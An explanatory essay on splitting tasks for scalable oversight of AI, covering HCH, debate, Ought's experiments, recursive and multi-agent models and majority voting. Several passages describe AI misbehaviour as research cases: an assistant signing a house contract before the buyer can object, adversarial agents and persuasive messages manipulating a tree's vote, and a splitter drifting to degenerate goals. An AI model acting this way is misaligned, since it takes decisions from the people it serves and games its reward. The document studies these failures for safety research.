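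In his later posts, he instead assigns each statement a difficulty, which is how hard it is for a particular person to verify. Splitting a statement helps if that person can verify each part more easily than the whole. He writes a short algebra proof in two ways. One has seven claims, several of which depend on how a certain number α is built. The other has three, one of which is only that a positive number with the right property exists. A reader who accepts that claim never has to think about how to build α, and a reader who doubts it can ask for the four claims that support it. Both versions are correct, but the shorter one is less work for most readers.

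### A good split can exist without anyone finding it

Harth argued that the Factored Cognition Hypothesis, on which HCH depends, covers at least two different claims. The version for debate is that every question has a tree of claims supporting its correct answer, in which a person can verify every claim at the bottom. The version for HCH is that HCH answers every question correctly.

In an idealised debate, a very capable AI system chooses the claims, so a good tree only has to exist. In HCH, people who don't yet know the answer have to come up with the tree. Harth described debate as nearly the same as HCH with an oracle that supplies the right split at every node.

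His example is the proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. A useful sub-question is whether, given any finite list of primes, one can construct a prime that isn't on it. One can, by multiplying the numbers on the list and adding 1. No prime on the list divides the result, so any prime factor of the result is missing from the list. For example, 2, 3 and 5 give 31, which is itself prime, while 3 and 5 give 16, whose prime factor 2 is not on the list. Most people can follow this argument once they see it, but many would never think to ask the sub-question.

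Suppose there are a million ways to explain an answer, only one is easy enough for the node to use, and the node has time to examine a hundred at random. It will find the easy one once in 10,000 attempts. Similarly, the guarantee in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that an honest debater can win holds only if the debater can work out and answer the sub-questions at every node within a limited time.

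### How people choose where to split

People also have to break down everyday tasks. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (Correa, Ho and colleagues, 2023) proposes that they choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning without making the result much worse. In the paper's example, someone who wants to go from work to the post office but has never planned that route may find it easier to go to a familiar café first and plan the rest from there.

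In their model, the value of heading for a subgoal is the expected value of

−(number of steps) − (planning time).

Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and 30 units of planning, so its value is −40. Going through the café takes 12 steps but only 10 units of planning, so its value is −22 and the detour is better. In the model, people reuse subgoals across many journeys, so the score for a set of subgoals is its average value over all the journeys someone might make.

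Correa and colleagues analysed 11,117 small networks of places and tested 806 people on 30 of them. Their theory fitted people's choices best among those that derive subgoals from a general principle. A simple rule of thumb, choosing places that lie on many of the shortest routes between other places (high *betweenness centrality*), fitted even better. Their theory helps to explain why this rule works, since such places are useful subgoals for many journeys.

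In these route-planning tasks, a poor subgoal only makes the journey longer or harder to plan. In recursive oversight, it can make the answer wrong, and whoever chose it may never find out. If people split questions the way they plan routes, they will tend to choose the parts that are easiest to think about. Someone defending a network will easily think of servers and routers as separate topics, but the interaction between them takes more effort to plan for. The experiment did not test whether people leave out such parts, but it gives some reason to expect that they will.

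### Could HCH find good splits for hard questions?

Harth doubted that HCH could find good ways to split very hard questions, mainly because people improve their questions as they learn. Someone comparing the AI prospects of China and the United States may realise only after a while that they should ask what share of each country's effort goes into general AI. Harth noticed this in his own work too, when two of his early posts answered sub-questions that turned out to be poor ones. He could not have known this before writing them.

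He offered a rough model in which each answer increases a person's understanding of a problem by a fraction c of what they already understand. After t questions, their understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ. A node that gains 10% from each answer and has time for 20 questions reaches about 6.7 times its starting point. A person who thinks alone for many years might gain only a thousandth as much from each question, because they have to answer it themselves in a few seconds. After 100,000 questions, they would reach about 22,000 times their starting point. In this model, the number of times someone can switch between asking and learning matters more than the quality of each answer.

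A node could ask for help with splitting a question, for example by asking "What is the best way to think about this question?" Harth did not think this solved the problem, since finding the perfect questions should be about as hard as finding the answer. A node that asks again halfway through also has to explain everything it has learned so far. It receives the results of a thousand hours of work by others only as text, so it does not gain the understanding that produced them.

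Much depends on how well nodes can pass on what they have understood. In Harth's model, a node that multiplies its understanding by 6.7 could write down what it has learned and hand the problem to a fresh node. If half the understanding survives each handover, ten nodes still multiply the initial understanding by about 185,000. If only a tenth survives, each handover loses more than the next node gains. The model therefore shows that HCH fails if too much is lost in writing, not that it must fail, and Harth had no measurement of how much is lost.

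Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised Harth's posts for a newsletter, liked the series but was not convinced by this conclusion. Harth had ruled out brute force, in which the tree tries every possible split, but Shah saw no reason to do so. Iterated amplification aims to approximate a tree of perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ people, or about 10³⁰, and he did not expect reasoning on that scale to look anything like one person's. If each node asks two questions, such a tree is only 99 levels deep. Perfect training would reach that depth in 99 rounds, and he guessed that imperfect training might need a hundred times as many.

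By the conversion that Saunders used, a tree of 10³⁰ nodes could give about one node to every typical English message of 38 words, and 38 words is enough for two or three short sub-questions. Such a tree would find the question about primes, but not a split that depends on a new theory needing ten pages to explain, unless smaller steps led there. The nodes would also have to recognise a good split, which is easy for the question about primes but harder for a list of threats to a network.

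Harth objected to brute force because nobody can imitate it. At a billion billion answers a second, a tree of 10³⁰ answers would take about 32,000 years, so a trained model can match the tree only if a much shorter method gives the same result. Every task in OpenAI's toy experiments had such a method, a direct algorithm that the researchers pretended not to know. The experiments' success shows that training can sometimes replace a huge tree, but it gives little reason to think that a search through every possible split of an open research question has a shortcut too.

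John Wentworth, another critic of plans that depend on splitting problems, objected to Shah's argument for a different reason. He wrote that the problems of bureaucracy seem to get worse as human organisations grow, and that one could defend almost any proposal by suggesting that things might suddenly change at some enormous scale. Shah replied that copies of one agent would have less internal politics than a company.

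Small experiments may not settle the matter. Harth gave an 85% chance that Ought would fail to show people solving something like the hardest exercise in an unfamiliar textbook with at most 30 minutes each, up from the 50 to 60% he would have given before writing his posts. But Shah did not expect a small group to manage this without extra tricks either, so a failure would fit both views. For now, Shah's argument is a good reason not to call HCH incapable in principle, but Harth's doubts are more relevant to any tree that people could run or imitate soon.

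### Harmless steps with a harmful result

A decomposition can be dangerous even when every node is honest and competent. In Christiano's example, a node first asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values. It then asks "What behavior is best according to those values?" Each question seems harmless, but together they can produce an assistant that is no longer corrigible.

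The second question causes trouble because it asks for whatever scores highest on a fixed description. Suppose the home buyer forgot to mention noise, so the description gives it no weight. A cheap flat beside a railway scores best. The plan with the highest score might be to sign the contract before the buyer visits, because a visit could only cause delay or a change of mind. That plan takes the decision away from the buyer, although neither node intended this. One described the buyer's wishes accurately, and the other answered the question it received.

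Under the formal definition of an aggregator, this counts as a failure only if the original question asked for help that the buyer could still correct. If the top node treats the question as "What would best satisfy these preferences?", the sub-answers and the combined answer are all correct, but they answer the wrong question. A node could add a sub-question about which decisions the buyer wants to make in person, but it would have to know that the other two sub-questions are dangerous without it.

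Christiano concluded that, besides being sensible, the people in the tree need to understand and avoid the kinds of optimisation that make a system incorrigible. He thought a sufficiently paranoid person might conceivably manage this already, but he mainly hoped that researchers would come to understand the problem better.

### Ideas that are good at spreading

Christiano also worried about which ideas survive as messages pass through a large group. Nodes repeat some ideas and drop others, so the tree selects for ideas that people pass on, whether or not they are true. He feared that some patterns that spread this way could come to pursue their own goals. He thought reliability and security amplification could probably deal with this, but he found the problem confusing and said researchers lacked the tools to analyse it.

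Wentworth described how a node deep in the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument to support this. If the argument is persuasive, the node above passes it on. If one node in a million did this in cousin_it's tree of about 1.1 billion person-days, there would be about 1,100 such messages. When several reach the same node, the person there has to choose which to pass up, so the messages that reach the top will tend to be the most persuasive, even if nobody in the tree has bad intentions.

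Charlie Steiner analysed this in terms of *attractors*. An attractor is a set of messages where anyone who reads one will write another from the same set. His example is very sad text that makes people write more very sad text. Since people don't respond so predictably, he also considered sets whose messages only tend to produce others in the set. If a message has a 90% chance of producing another of its kind at each level, the pattern has about a 35% chance of lasting ten levels. At 99%, the chance is about 90%.

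Steiner argued that a lasting attractor has to repair itself. A precise pattern of flashing lights that brainwashes people into copying it would not last, because a small copying error would break it. He expected the strongest attractors to look like exaggerated ordinary behaviour. They might be a way of framing the problem that nobody thinks to question, an apparent solution to everything, an emotional tone, or a conspiracy theory that is hard to resist sharing. These would make the answers worse because they depend on human weaknesses rather than good reasoning. He thought good attractors were also possible, in which careful answers encourage more careful answers. He described all of this as speculation.

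A commenter objected that human research is open to the same influences, so if HCH is doomed for this reason, ordinary research is too. A reply listed some differences. HCH copies the same person everywhere, so every node has the same weaknesses. Its nodes can pass on much less than a person remembers from one day to the next, and each is expected to produce an answer. The commenter suggested using a group of different people instead of one, which would help with the shared weaknesses.

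Restricting the form of the answers would also help. A node that may only reply yes or no can't pass on a joke or a conspiracy theory, though it can still be persuaded to give the wrong reply. But the restriction would also stop the node checking the router from mentioning the fault that seemed harmless.

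## What happened when people and models split up real tasks

From September to November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers tried to solve maths puzzles in relay, an experiment Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*. The puzzles came from Project Euler, a website whose problems need some mathematical insight and a working program. Each player got ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then passed both to someone who hadn't seen any of the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

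The players started 40 problems, put in 48 hours and solved four. These results are weak evidence about relays in general, because Goldhaber and Evans didn't rigorously compare them with people working alone, and 15 of the problems never got more than five players. The way the chains failed is more informative. The longest had 41 players and never reached an answer, probably because of a bug in one line of code. Nobody found and fixed it because ten minutes was too short to understand a program of that size. One player recalled sometimes opening ten pages of notes and spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which doesn't require understanding the wider problem.

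Every player in the relay could see the original problem, and each passed the work to the next instead of dividing it into subtasks, so the relay tested handovers more than splitting. It also tested only whether people could find the answer. Project Euler checks answers automatically, so nobody had to decide whether to trust an answer.

### Judges who never saw the whole text

Ought's later experiments tested whether people could decide what to trust. Ought had started by asking people to do tasks in pieces, but found that any interesting task needed an extremely large tree of subtasks. In March 2019 it switched to splitting up the evaluation of finished answers. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a judge who has to decide what a critic thought of an album but can read at most 650 characters of the critic's review, which is always longer than that. Two experts who have read the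 whole review offer rival answers. One is honest and the other tries to trick the judge, though neither can misquote the review. The judge can ask up to six questions. Each question also gets two rival answers, and a different judge chooses between them in the same way. This continues until a judge decides without asking anything.

Ought could not show that this worked reliably. One tree ran for over two months, with 42 sub-questions and 195 assignments for 22 people, without producing an answer to the top-level question. Ought had also hoped that players would discover good ways of questioning the experts as they tried to win, but many of the strategies they found suited only album reviews and the rules of this game. It concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, would have to focus on developing strategies. This supports Saunders's idea of writing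 a manual in advance, rather than hoping that sensible people will split questions well without one.

In the next experiment, the judges no longer chose the questions. For *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had experts read film reviews by Roger Ebert and write one claim about each, either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that undermined each step. A judge saw a single step, for example one sub-claim with up to 200 characters of quotations for it and 200 against, and estimated how likely it was to be true. At least four people judged each step, and a claim passed only if all its steps passed.

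With the best settings Ought could find, judges who saw a claim with no evidence classified 55% of the claims correctly, which was no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 65% when they also saw quotations, and to 69% when the argument had a layer of sub-claims between the claim and the quotations. In that last version, the method accepted only one of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

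These figures are flattering because Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the data. Three other settings gave between 55% and 67%. The results don't show that the extra layer helped. Ought's staff also wrote both the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited a tree of this depth.

The individual mistakes show that a step can be short to read and still be hard to judge. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. Its supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats", which sounds convincing. The full review makes it fairly clear that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but no short quotation does. With one of the settings, the judges passed nine false claims. They overlooked missing evidence in eight of these, and a single step was too complicated in eight (mostly the same ones). The judges also rejected twelve true claims, and mistakes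 by the expert who built the argument contributed substantially to eight of those rejections.

### Splits designed for the person checking

If people often split tasks badly, a model might learn to do it for them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, using 30 programming problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve. Thirty programmers, 11 of them experts, spent 177 hours repairing GPT-4's programs. Some received the original program, and others a version that a model had divided into smaller functions, each with a description of what it should do.

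To find out which divisions help, the researchers measured the *assistive value* of each:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt,

where eval(Aₜ) is the fraction of tests that the program passes after someone has worked on it for time t. Suppose two programs start at zero and people have an hour to repair them. If one passes every test from minute 20 and the other from minute 50, their scores are 40 and 10. The researchers then gave GPT-4 examples of good and bad divisions, with the programmers' comments, and asked it to criticise, improve and rank new ones.

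With these divisions, non-experts fully repaired 63.3% of the programs, up from 30.0%, and experts repaired 90%, up from 56.7%. The learned divisions also beat a fixed rule that put every loop and "if" statement in its own function. The divisions helped very little on easy problems. When people had to guess which of two divisions would be more helpful, they were right 49.5% of the time, no better than a coin toss. GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, was right 62.5% of the time after seeing records of earlier repairs.

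This is the best evidence so far that the way a task is split can improve oversight, since the programmers were finding and correcting a model's mistakes. It doesn't show anything about small shares of the work, because each programmer could read the whole program. They could also run it on a few example tests, which someone judging an economic policy can't do.

Answers can also improve overall while oversight gets worse. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that when a model split up safety-related questions and sent people the parts where its confidence was lowest, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on the questions that the model got wrong by itself, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

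### Early experiments with models

A hand-written program did all the splitting in Christiano and colleagues' five toy problems, and the first real test on long texts came three years later. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise short sections of a novel, then to summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. People could compare the summaries quickly without having read the book, so the experiment tested oversight as well as accuracy. About 5% of the book summaries matched the quality of human ones. One clear weakness is that someone who reads only the summaries can't notice an important event that all of them leave out.

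An Anthropic study, *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), had a model answer sub-questions in separate contexts. The model's written reasoning then reflected how it reached its answers more faithfully than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did, which made the model easier to check. Its answers were less accurate, though sometimes only slightly.

EleutherAI, a group that studies open language models, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic. With one level of nesting, the model got 66.35% right when it worked in steps and 15.4% when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures were 17.2% and 1.6%. Splitting the problem into steps helped at every depth, but deeper problems took more steps, and a single wrong step made the final answer wrong.

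These figures don't describe what models can do now. For long texts, models that write their own code to divide a document have replaced the fixed procedure of summarizing sections and then summarizing those summaries.

### When recursion helps with long texts

*Recursive Language Models* has the most detailed results for this newer approach, in which the user's text stays outside the model. The experiments measure accuracy, cost and running time, but not whether a person could check the answers. One version writes code but can't make further model calls, so readers can separate the benefit of delegation from that of keeping the text outside.

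GPT-5 alone scored zero on questions that required several documents out of a thousand, because the full set didn't fit in its context window. The version with one level of calls reached 91.3%, but the version with no calls reached 88.0%, and an ordinary coding agent with the documents in a file reached 94.0%. Delegation therefore accounts for very little of the gain.

It mattered much more on a task that involved comparing nearly every pair of entries in a long list. The table shows how the score on this task changed with the permitted depth, alongside the scores of Qwen3-Coder, an open model, on questions about large programs. These two sets of results show the steadiest rise and the steadiest fall with depth.

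| Set-up | GPT-5, pairs of entries | Qwen3-Coder, questions about programs |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.1 | 20.0 |
| Code, no further calls | 43.9 | 66.0 |
| One level of calls | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| Two levels | 65.5 | 54.0 |
| Three levels | 76.0 | 44.0 |

Qwen3-Coder made many more coding errors than GPT-5. When its sub-calls could also write code and make sub-calls of their own, they made the same kinds of errors, and the failures spread. The right number of levels of sub-calls therefore depends on how reliably each call can do its own small task.

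In the same paper, GPT-5.2 took a test made of problems whose parts depend on one another. It solved 38.7% by itself and 50.6% as a recursive model, but on the mathematics problems recursion cut its score from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the researchers added hints about how to decompose the problems, the recursive model's mathematics score rose to 32.0% and its overall score to 65.6%. The model and the recursive machinery had not changed, so the earlier drop in mathematics came largely from how the model had divided the work. But the hints came from people who already knew how the problems were built, and someone with a new question will not have that knowledge.

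### Training the node that splits

If how a task is split matters this much, it makes sense to train the node that splits it. *Recursive Language Models* trains an 8-billion-parameter model to do this, using 1,000 records of a larger model working on unrelated tasks. Its performance as a recursive model improved by a median of 28% across four tests. The training focused on the top node because the researchers considered answering a sub-question roughly the same skill as ordinary reasoning.

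Experiments with teams of small models support this choice. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) paired a coordinator of 8 billion parameters with sub-agents of three sizes on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and other tools. When the coordinator could reason before acting, the team scored 23.0 with sub-agents of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0 with 8 billion and 23.6 with 32 billion. Making the sub-agents almost twenty times as large barely changed the result. These are low scores from small models, and larger sub-agents might matter more on tasks with harder parts.

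*Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) found something similar. Nine models, from one with 494 million parameters to a frontier model, all scored the same on the sub-tasks. But ordinary code did every part with a fixed procedure, so the models had little to get wrong. Larger models still did better on the one task the researchers couldn't decompose. So a good split can make the worker's ability unimportant, but only if the task can be split that way.

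*StructRL* (2026) trains robots on kitchen chores, using a language model to divide each chore into parts and rewarding the robots for each part they finish. Replacing Claude Opus 4.8 with a much smaller open model lowered the robots' success rate only from 49.1% to 45.7%. This may be because many of the chores have fairly obvious parts, such as putting a kettle on the stove and then on the lit burner.

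It is harder to decide how to reward a splitter, because its workers can succeed at the wrong sub-tasks. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026), one model proposes intermediate goals and a second writes code to reach each one, so that the finished program turns given inputs into given outputs. In the full method, the first model learns from both examples of correct goals and the second model's success. Without the examples, it drifted towards degenerate goals. Only 2 to 9% of its splits were correct, yet results on the training tasks kept improving. The two models together solved fewer than 20% of new tasks. This result comes from a single training run, but such a failure is to be expected.

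The examples alone were not enough either, because the second model couldn't always act on a correct goal. Whoever splits a task has to know what the workers can do as well as what the task requires.

*Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, which summarises a 2025 position paper, proposes training a model to split a task into sub-tasks that a weaker model or a person can judge, and rewarding it when the combined answer is correct. It reports no results and lists reward hacking, in which a system earns its reward without doing what the designers wanted, as an open problem. The programming experiment suggests that the model would also need examples of good splits, which someone would have to supply for tasks that nobody can check alone. To compute the reward, someone must also already know the correct answer.

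### One agent or several

A coordinator with sub-agents is often no more accurate than one agent that does everything. In the largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on six kinds of task, comparing a single agent with four ways of organising a group. One group had a coordinator that assigned work and combined the results. The others had agents that worked separately, agents that all talked to each other, or a mixture. The single agent was given more rounds of work so that it had the same total budget as the groups.

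The coordinator raised the average score on financial analysis from 0.349 to 0.631, a gain of 80.8%. The questions were easy to split into parts, and it was easy to combine the results. The single agent had searched the news and then company filings, and covered too little. Sub-agents could search these sources at the same time.

On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every group did worse than the single agent. The group with a coordinator scored 0.282, against 0.568 for the single agent. The researchers read the records to see why. To make a wall out of diorite, a kind of stone, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts the stone in the right places and makes the wall. The coordinator instead had one agent research the recipe, another check what materials were available, and a third make the wall. Looking up a recipe is instant and every agent can already see the materials, so the group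 spent its budget on messages about unnecessary work.

Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents usually stopped helping when a single agent already scored above about 45%. This threshold is a rough guide at best, since the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in the results. On office tasks, a single agent scored 62.9%, and agents that talked to each other still did slightly better.

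The models in this study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer the strongest, and several later comparisons favour the single agent. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), adding a planner helped weaker models modestly, but a single agent remained competitive and cost less. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), agents had 24 hours to do machine-learning engineering. The researchers let the agent delegate, ran three copies in parallel, or let the copies send each other messages. None of these setups did significantly better than one agent working alone, though the three copies had to share one computer, which may have hidden some benefit. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) reports that using several agents often helps little, even on difficult competition mathematics.

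*OrchBench* (2026) suggests a reason. It tests plans for dividing work in a simulation, where an agent that fills its context window has to keep compressing its earlier work. With a window of 16,000 tokens, groups of agents scored 0.302 higher on quality than a single agent. With 128,000, the advantage was 0.007, and groups did worse in 82% of the combinations of model and problem. They stayed well ahead only on problems with 100 sub-tasks, where a single agent still had to compress its work 240 times on average. GPT-5's window holds 272,000 tokens, so many tasks that once needed several agents may now fit in one agent's window. This benefit of delegation shrinks as models improve, and it is unrelated to whether a person can judge the result.

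Some groups still do much better than one agent because they coordinate, not because they divide the task. *AgentRadio* (2026) compared several ways of running Claude Opus 4.6 on long tasks. One agent solved 32.3% of them. Running it six times and keeping the best attempt raised this to 37.9%, at $17.76 per task. Dividing each task among agents did about as well as the six runs, for less than a third of the price. When four agents could also negotiate and stay aware of each other's work, they solved 62.1%, at $19.45 per task.

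Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from communication between the agents. The engineer who doubted that a hundred people could replace his team of ten had made the same point about overlapping knowledge. This is awkward for oversight, because Christiano's security argument depends on nodes that see very little, and this experiment gained its accuracy by letting them see more. The scores in these comparisons also don't measure whether a person could tell a right answer from a wrong one. Even on financial analysis, the coordinator earned less than two thirds of the marks on average, so someone who read its reports would still have to work out which parts to believe.

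## How errors add up across a tree and how repetition reduces them

A node can be right nearly every time and still belong to a tree that is usually wrong. The house tree has 145 nodes, counting the buyer. Suppose each one errs 1% of the time, even when the reports it reads are correct, and the final answer is sound only if every node is right. The chance of that is

0.99¹⁴⁵ ≈ 0.23.

The larger version of the tree, in which each feature node consults three sources, has 505 nodes. Its chance is about 0.6%.

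This case is too strict for most house searches, because a wrong noise report changes nothing if the buyer can't afford the neighbourhood. *Toward a reliability theory of AI compound systems*, a research note, separates branches that must all succeed from alternatives, where one success is enough. Three necessary branches that are each right 60% of the time are all right only 22% of the time. Three independent attempts at the same question include at least one right answer 94% of the time, but somebody still has to recognise it.

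The note also gives a bound for mixed trees. A set of nodes is essential if the final answer can be wrong only when at least one of them fails. The chance of a wrong answer is at most the sum of their failure rates. If an essential set in the house tree has 20 nodes, the answer is wrong at most 20% of the time.

### Three copies of every node

The standard remedy in computing is to do each calculation three times and take the majority answer. If each copy errs with probability e, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when two or three copies are wrong:

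3e²(1 − e) + e³.

For e = 0.01 this is 0.000298, or about one error in 3,400 instead of one in 100. The strict house tree is then right with probability (1 − 0.000298)¹⁴⁵, which is about 96%.

This calculation assumes that each question has one right answer, so correct copies always agree, and that vote counting never fails. It also assumes, pessimistically, that any two wrong copies agree with each other. Finally, it assumes that the buyer can be copied like any other node, which is true in HCH but not in real life.

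The number of calls depends on how the copies are arranged. If all three copies of a node read the same voted reports from the level below, the tree needs 435 calls. If each copy instead requests its own reports, and the same happens at every level below, the tree needs 10,299.

Most of the improvement depends on copies of the same node failing independently of each other. Independence between different nodes matters much less, because by the bound above, the voted tree's failure rate is at most 145 × 0.000298, or 4.3%, however the errors of different nodes are related.

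Now suppose that a tenth of each node's errors are common to all three copies, perhaps because the question is misleading or the crime figures are out of date. With probability 0.001, all three are wrong together. Otherwise each copy errs independently with probability 0.009/0.999, or about 0.00901, which keeps its total error rate at 1%. The majority's error rate is

0.001 + 0.999 × [3(0.00901)²(0.99099) + (0.00901)³] ≈ 0.00124.

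The whole tree is then right about 84% of the time. The table shows that further copies hardly help once the shared errors dominate.

| Copies of each node | No shared errors | A tenth of errors shared | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| 3 | 95.8% | 83.5% | 47.8% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 86.4% | 48.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 86.5% | 48.3% |

Shared errors needn't be all or nothing. In another common model, each copy gets a score with a shared part and a private part, and errs when the score falls below a cut-off. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two copies, and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Both *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) and *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derive the error rate of a majority of unlimited size:

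Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ).

If one copy errs 20% of the time and ρ is 0.5, using an unlimited number of copies still leaves an error rate of about 12%. With the same ρ, if one copy errs 1% of the time, the rate falls to about 0.05%. That is low enough for the strict house tree to be right 93% of the time, but a tree with a million essential nodes would almost certainly be wrong.

A majority vote can be wrong more often than its average voter. Suppose three people answer ten questions. The first and second both get question 1 wrong, the second and third get question 2 wrong, and the first and third get question 3 wrong. Each person has made two mistakes, but the majority vote is wrong on three questions. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows that a majority vote's error rate is never more than twice its average voter's.

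Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not show which model is right. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, the best panel of three scored only 0.06 percentage points above the best single judge.

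These comparisons involve different models answering whole questions, so they don't measure how often copies of one model share errors on the tiny questions at the bottom of a tree. But they suggest that the first column of the table is optimistic. For a real tree, the useful measurement is how often two copies fail on the same question, which is hard to estimate from the error rate of one copy.

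Voting in stages can also lose information. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) considers nine workers who report to three leads, three workers to each. If each lead passes on the number of positive votes, the supervisor can add them up and reach the same verdict as a direct vote. If each lead passes on only the majority verdict, the result can change. For example, suppose five of the nine workers are right, but three of them report to one lead and one to each of the others. Two of the three leads then pass on the wrong answer, and the final verdict is wrong. When workers err independently 30% of the time, a direct vote is wrong 9.9% of the time and a vote on the leads' verdicts is wrong 12.0% of the time.

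### Christiano's reliability amplification

Christiano wanted to prevent a worse failure than a mistaken crime figure, which is an agent working against the person it should be helping. In his model, an agent drawn at random is usually safe on every question, but has a small probability ε of being adversarial. Delegation makes adversarial agents more likely to affect the result. If a stronger agent is a group of ten weaker ones, each with a 1% chance of being adversarial, the group has about a 10% chance of containing a bad member, which may spoil the whole result. For ten such groups combined, or 100 agents, the chance is about 63%.

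Reliability amplification is meant to undo this damage. Three agents discuss the problem, and each proposes an action. Each agent can then approve any number of proposals, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

If all three agents are safe, the group should choose a safe action. If two or three are adversarial, it will probably fail, but when each agent has an ε = 1% chance of being adversarial, this happens in only about 0.03% of groups. The important case is one adversarial agent and two safe ones, which occurs about 2.9% of the time. Choosing a proposal at random would then pick the bad one a third of the time, making the group no more reliable than a single agent. So the safe agents have to do better than chance at recognising each other or good actions.

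If they always succeed, the error rate falls from ε to about 3ε², or 0.03%. Christiano considered a reduction to the order of ε² basically the best case. If the bad proposal still wins a tenth of the time when one agent is adversarial, the group fails about 0.32% of the time. That is about a third of a single agent's 1%, but it is still proportional to ε.

On a question that misleads 60% of agents, a majority of three fails 65% of the time. Christiano left such questions to security amplification.

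Ordinary voting relies on a single right answer, but many tasks have several. Christiano imagined a task with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks an answer at random. If the agents with good answers can't agree on one, there may be no way to tell the good answers from the bad one, and the error rate stays at 1%.

The problem is worse when an agent has to act repeatedly. Three safe agents might propose good first steps that belong to three different plans. Once the group takes one of these steps, only the agent that proposed it knows how to continue, and the other two can't take over if it fails. Christiano answered that the agents would have to develop a shared plan that any of them could follow. In the house tree, one copy of the buyer might divide the task by city, another by price and a third by commuting time. They would have to settle on one division before the copies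 lower down could receive the same questions.

A different problem arises when one agent is much more capable than the others, because it may be able to win an argument when it is wrong. Even if it can't get its own proposal accepted, it can tip the vote towards the worse of the two safe agents' proposals without their noticing. When ε is 1%, about 3% of the groups contain at least one bad agent, so if one very capable bad agent can always get its way, the group fails about three times as often as a single agent. Christiano thought any scheme of this kind would probably need members of roughly equal ability.

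Discussion also takes time. A worker with 15 minutes who spends ten of them criticising other people's proposals has five left for the task. Christiano did not know whether a design could make up for this.

Discussion between models may not be worth that time. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three agents answered questions and then debated them. The debate's most consistent effect was to strengthen agreement on wrong answers. The agents' errors also became more correlated, so a vote after the debate had less independent evidence to combine. In *SLMJury*, no debate between judges beat the group's strongest member working alone. The agents in these experiments weren't trying to sabotage anything, so the results don't show how well safe agents could spot a hostile one. But they are a good reason to collect independent answers before any discussion.

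### Gaining capability and reliability together

Christiano planned to alternate two steps. *Capability amplification* combines agents into a more able one, as HCH does, but makes failure more likely. *Reliability amplification* then makes failure less likely but gives up some ability. The procedure is useful only if the gains from the two steps outweigh the losses.

Let Δ′ be the ability gained in one capability step, and R′ the factor by which that step multiplies the chance of failure. Let Δ be the ability lost in one reliability step, and R the factor by which that step divides the chance of failure. Christiano's condition is

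Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The formula uses logarithms because repeated steps multiply the chance of failure but add to or subtract from ability. Suppose a capability step makes failure 100 times as likely and gains three units of ability, while a reliability step makes failure one tenth as likely and loses one unit. Two reliability steps then restore the original chance of failure after one capability step, and the three steps together gain one unit of ability. In the formula, with logarithms to base 10, the left side is 3/2 and the right side is 1.

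The condition is easier to meet if a vote does reduce the error to about 3ε², because R then grows as ε shrinks. Suppose a capability step multiplies the error by ten. If an agent starts with a 1% error rate, the step raises it to 10% and a vote lowers it only to 2.8%, which is worse than at the start. If the agent starts at 0.1%, the step raises the rate to 1% and the vote lowers it to 0.03%, which is better. In this example, the procedure helps only if the initial error rate is below about 0.33%.

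Christiano thought it quite plausible, but not certain, that some pair of steps would meet his condition. He also expected the reliability of the human and the training process to limit how low the error could go.

### A million steps without an error

In the most impressive demonstration of repeated voting so far, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), language models solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The solver must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. According to *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, the reasoning models that Apple had tested on the puzzle failed completely beyond about eight disks.

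The MAKER system gives each move to a separate agent. The agent receives the current position, the previous move and a fixed strategy. If the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, the agent moves that disk one peg clockwise. If it did, the agent makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. It returns its move and the new position, and the next agent receives both in full.

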